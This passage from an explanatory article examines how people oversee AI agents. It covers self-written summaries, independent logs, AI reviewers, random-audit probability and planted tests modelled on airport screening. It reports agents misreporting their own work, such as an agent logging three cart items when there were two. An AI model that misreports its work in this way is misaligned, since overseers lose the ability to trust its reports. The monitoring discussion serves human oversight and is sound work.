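In the third experiment, the researchers linked the checklist to the full record of the agent's steps and compared this version with the original display. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new version and 35 of 48 with the old one, which is not a meaningful difference. They took about 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with the new version, compared with 271 with the old one. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new version and 3.6 with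 the old one. The new display probably saved some time but also made people more confident in their mistakes.

*AgentStepper* (2026) reports a larger gain on a different task, finding faults in the program that runs a coding agent. Its tool works like a debugger and displays the agent's run as a series of events. Participants found the fault in 6 of 10 attempts with the tool and 2 of 12 without it. These numbers are small, and participants knew there was a fault to find. Unlike an agent's own summary, the tool also captured each change to the code as the agent made it, so participants could compare what the agent had said with what it had done.

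### Who writes the summary?

In the first Magentic-UI experiment, one participant asked for a pizza and added garlic puffs and fries. The agent logged that it had put three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained two.

A tidier summary can make such a mistake more convincing. The researchers made the checklists by hand and deliberately followed the agent's account, so they gave a green tick to a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as complete. They suspect that these ticks contributed to participants' misplaced confidence. Even an honest agent has the same problem when it summarises its own work, because a misunderstanding that caused errors in the work will usually cause errors in the summary too.

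An independent record comes from something the agent can't rewrite. The program that runs the agent can log each command, a version-control system can identify which lines changed, and the supplier's website can show what is in the cart. If the agent reports that all tests passed but the command log contains no test run, the reviewer has found a problem without reading any code. Software could automate many of these comparisons and show people only the mismatches. This would be useful because 23% of the complaints that Tang and colleagues collected involved agents misreporting their own work.

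Independent evidence can still be about the wrong thing, so reviewers need to know what a test covered as well as whether it passed. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* could run their own examples in a separate area of the screen or question the agent, yet most of the defects that the automatic checks didn't cover remained.

Recordings and screenshots have a similar limit. Many Magentic-UI participants preferred visual evidence, but some didn't open every screenshot when several supported one claim. Recordings take time to watch, so they help most when the summary links each claim to the relevant few seconds.

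### What can a second AI reviewer find?

Anthropic's automated check stopped most of the dangerous commands planted in its test, but finding flaws in finished code is harder. *PROBE* (2026) compared the bugs that coding agents found in software projects with those the maintainers later fixed. Agents asked to audit a whole project found less than 1% of the bugs that maintainers fixed. When a program organised the search, the best of ten models found 20.8%.

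At most 8.1% of any model's findings matched a bug that maintainers fixed, so a person would have to read at least 12 findings for each match. Most of the other findings were real bugs that the maintainers had not fixed. More capable models found more matches mainly by reporting more bugs, which also gives people more to read.

Asking the same model to review the code again may not help much. For a given type of bug, one model's repeated runs typically overlapped with each other about six times as much as they did with the maintainers' fixes. A person who knows what customers need can therefore find problems that several AI reviewers would all miss.

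*SWEeper-Bench* (2026) suggests that people can help most by finding bugs and leaving the repairs to agents. It tested agents on 200 tasks in web applications with bugs that appear only after a particular series of actions, such as a coupon that the cart accepts and the checkout rejects. When the agents received a detailed description of the bug, all five models passed about 96% of the tasks. When they had to find the bug themselves, identifying the faulty behaviour was the biggest obstacle. The owner of an online shop could therefore spend ten minutes trying to buy something, then describe whatever goes wrong for the agent to fix.

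### Coming back later

Eight of the 12 participants in the first Magentic-UI experiment wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else. Notifications and task inboxes make this possible, but people still have to work out what happened while they were away. One participant said that after missing a point, "it's hard for me to go back". The trial of the ParallelPilot dashboard left out code review, so it provides little evidence on whether an inbox helps people catch errors.

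Being able to undo an agent's actions makes catching a mistake late more useful. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses were about giving agents firm limits, visible actions or reversible effects. Four of the Magentic-UI participants wanted to return to a faulty step, change it and let the agent continue from there. This could save much of the time that participants in Zhou and colleagues' study spent waiting for agents to redo work.

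A checkpoint reduces the damage from an error but doesn't make anyone more likely to notice it. If a checkpoint cuts the time to restore a file from an hour to a minute, a developer can reasonably check the agent's edits less often. But restoring the project's files can't recall an email or make a leaked password secret again, so those actions need as much checking as before.

### How much can a random audit catch?

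A company with thousands of agent sessions can have someone read a random sample. Let *f* be the fraction of sessions the company reads and *d* the chance that a reader spots the problem in a bad session. The company catches a particular bad session only if it picks that session and the reader spots the problem, which has a probability of *f* × *d*. If there are *n* bad sessions and the company's chances of catching each are independent, then

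chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *fd*)ⁿ

With *f* = 5%, *d* = 0.5 and *n* = 20, each bad session has a 97.5% chance of being missed. The chance that all 20 are missed is 0.975²⁰, or about 60%, so the audit has about a 40% chance of catching at least one. To raise this to 90%, the company would have to read about 22% of its sessions.

Only the product of *f* and *d* matters, so reading more sessions can make up for reading each one less carefully. Suppose a five-minute skim spots 20% of problems and a 15-minute reading spots 50%. An hour allows 12 skims or four careful readings. Since 12 × 0.2 = 2.4 and 4 × 0.5 = 2, skimming would catch slightly more bad sessions in the long run. Before choosing, a team could measure both rates by planting errors in sessions.

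The formula overestimates the chance of a catch if readers share a blind spot. If all 20 bad sessions contain the same kind of flaw, and the company's only reader has a 50% chance of knowing how to recognise it, the average *d* is still 0.5, but the chance of a catch falls from 40% to 32%. Reading more sessions can't raise that chance above 50%. A second reader with different expertise would help more than a larger sample.

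Staff usually catch far more bad sessions when they read suspicious ones first. Suppose 20 of 1,000 sessions are bad, and staff have time to read 50 and recognize half of the bad ones they read. If they chose all 50 at random, they would catch half a bad session on average. If an AI monitor flagged 30 sessions, including 16 of the bad ones, and staff read those plus 20 others at random, they would catch about eight. The 20 random sessions add almost nothing to that total, but only they can reveal what the monitor misses.

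Even a steady audit can take a long time to find a recurring problem. At *f* = 5% and *d* = 0.5, the first bad session the company catches is, on average, the 40th to occur. That may be acceptable if the agent keeps formatting invoices badly, because the company can correct them and change the agent's instructions, but not if the agent keeps sending customers' addresses to strangers.

Catching a mistake late is most useful when the agent would otherwise repeat it, or when the harm grows with time. A shop that discovers an exposed payment password after a week can still change it before a thief uses it, but if the shop discovers a payment to the wrong supplier, it may have to ask for the money back. Irreversible actions need a check beforehand, and a later audit can test whether that check works.

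### Could planted tests keep reviewers alert?

Airports show baggage screeners false threats by inserting X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into the images of passengers' bags. When a screener reports a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether it inserted one. If it did, the screener must examine the bag again without the false image. In the European Union, screeners who miss too many false threats must take extra training.

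In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 screeners took at one European airport over four years. The system inserted a threat into 2.9% of images. Screeners who did better on the inserted images also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. For each standard deviation above the average score, a screener's odds of passing a covert test were almost one and a half times as high.

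These results support using planted images to measure performance, but they don't show how much the images improve it. Detection of planted threats rose over the four years, possibly because screeners had become familiar with the pictures, and the study had no comparison group that worked without planted images. Screeners also found planted threats more often than real smuggled items, of which they caught 79%. A team that tested its code reviewers with planted flaws would probably overestimate how many real flaws they catch.

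Laboratory experiments provide better evidence that planted targets keep people alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues had 102 students search images for a letter T among similar shapes. Only 10% of the ordinary images contained a T. When the researchers added images known to contain a T and gave feedback on them, students found more Ts in the ordinary images, without a noticeable rise in false alarms. A later experiment suggested that the planted images worked by making targets seem more common, not through feedback alone.

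The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When students searched for both the letters T and O, planting mostly one letter mainly helped them find that letter. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a similar result, in which adding water bottles to 44% of luggage images did not help people find rare guns. Planting failed tests in pull requests may therefore do little to help reviewers notice a leaked password.

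Chen and Howe found drawbacks to planting targets in their own experiments, which compared two ways of using the same number of image inspections. In one, two people examined every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person examined each image, and the time saved went to planted targets. With realistic images, planting targets led people to find more real ones but also to raise more false alarms, so they were no better at telling targets from non-targets. In an earlier version with simpler images, they also took 23 seconds instead of 14 to declare an image clear. A false alarm about a permission prompt wastes a few seconds, but one about a pull request may start another round of work.

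Some simpler ways to make people look harder have failed. Becker and colleagues cite experiments in which an eye tracker showed people the parts of an image they hadn't yet looked at, but people neither searched more thoroughly nor missed fewer rare targets. A review tool that marks unread files could fail in the same way. Drivers have similarly met the requirements of their cars' gaze monitors with glances too short to take in a hazard.

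To do the same with agents, a company would first need realistic errors. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate 600 inserted images, and found that 34% had visible flaws or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The equivalent for a developer would be a command that erases an entire disk. Bugs that the project has already fixed would make better tests. An AI model could invent new ones more cheaply, but they might resemble the bugs that AI reviewers already find.

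The test must also be harmless if the reviewer misses it. For a permission prompt, the system can change only the displayed text, as Anthropic did. For a pull request, the system must block the altered code from being merged even if the reviewer approves it. It must then show the reviewer the original code, which may contain a real flaw. The company should also run some tests without immediate feedback. Buser and colleagues warn that once the system tells a screener that a suspicious bag contains no false threat, the screener may wrongly assume the bag is safe.

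Another obstacle is that distinguishing strong reviewers from weak ones takes many tests. At the airport, it took about 100 per screener for even moderate reliability and several hundred for high reliability. If 2.9% of items are tests, 100 tests require about 3,450 items. A developer who answered 200 permission prompts a day would reach that number in 17 days, but Anthropic's researchers, who together read about 50 agent runs a week, would need more than a year.

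A team can measure its reviewers' overall detection rate much sooner than it can rank them individually. If ten reviewers each took ten tests, the team could estimate that rate to within roughly ten percentage points. It could then use the measured rate as *d* in the audit formula. If its reviewers spot 25% of problems instead of the 50% it had assumed, its chance of catching at least one of 20 bad sessions is 22% instead of 40%, and it would have to read twice as many sessions to make up the difference.
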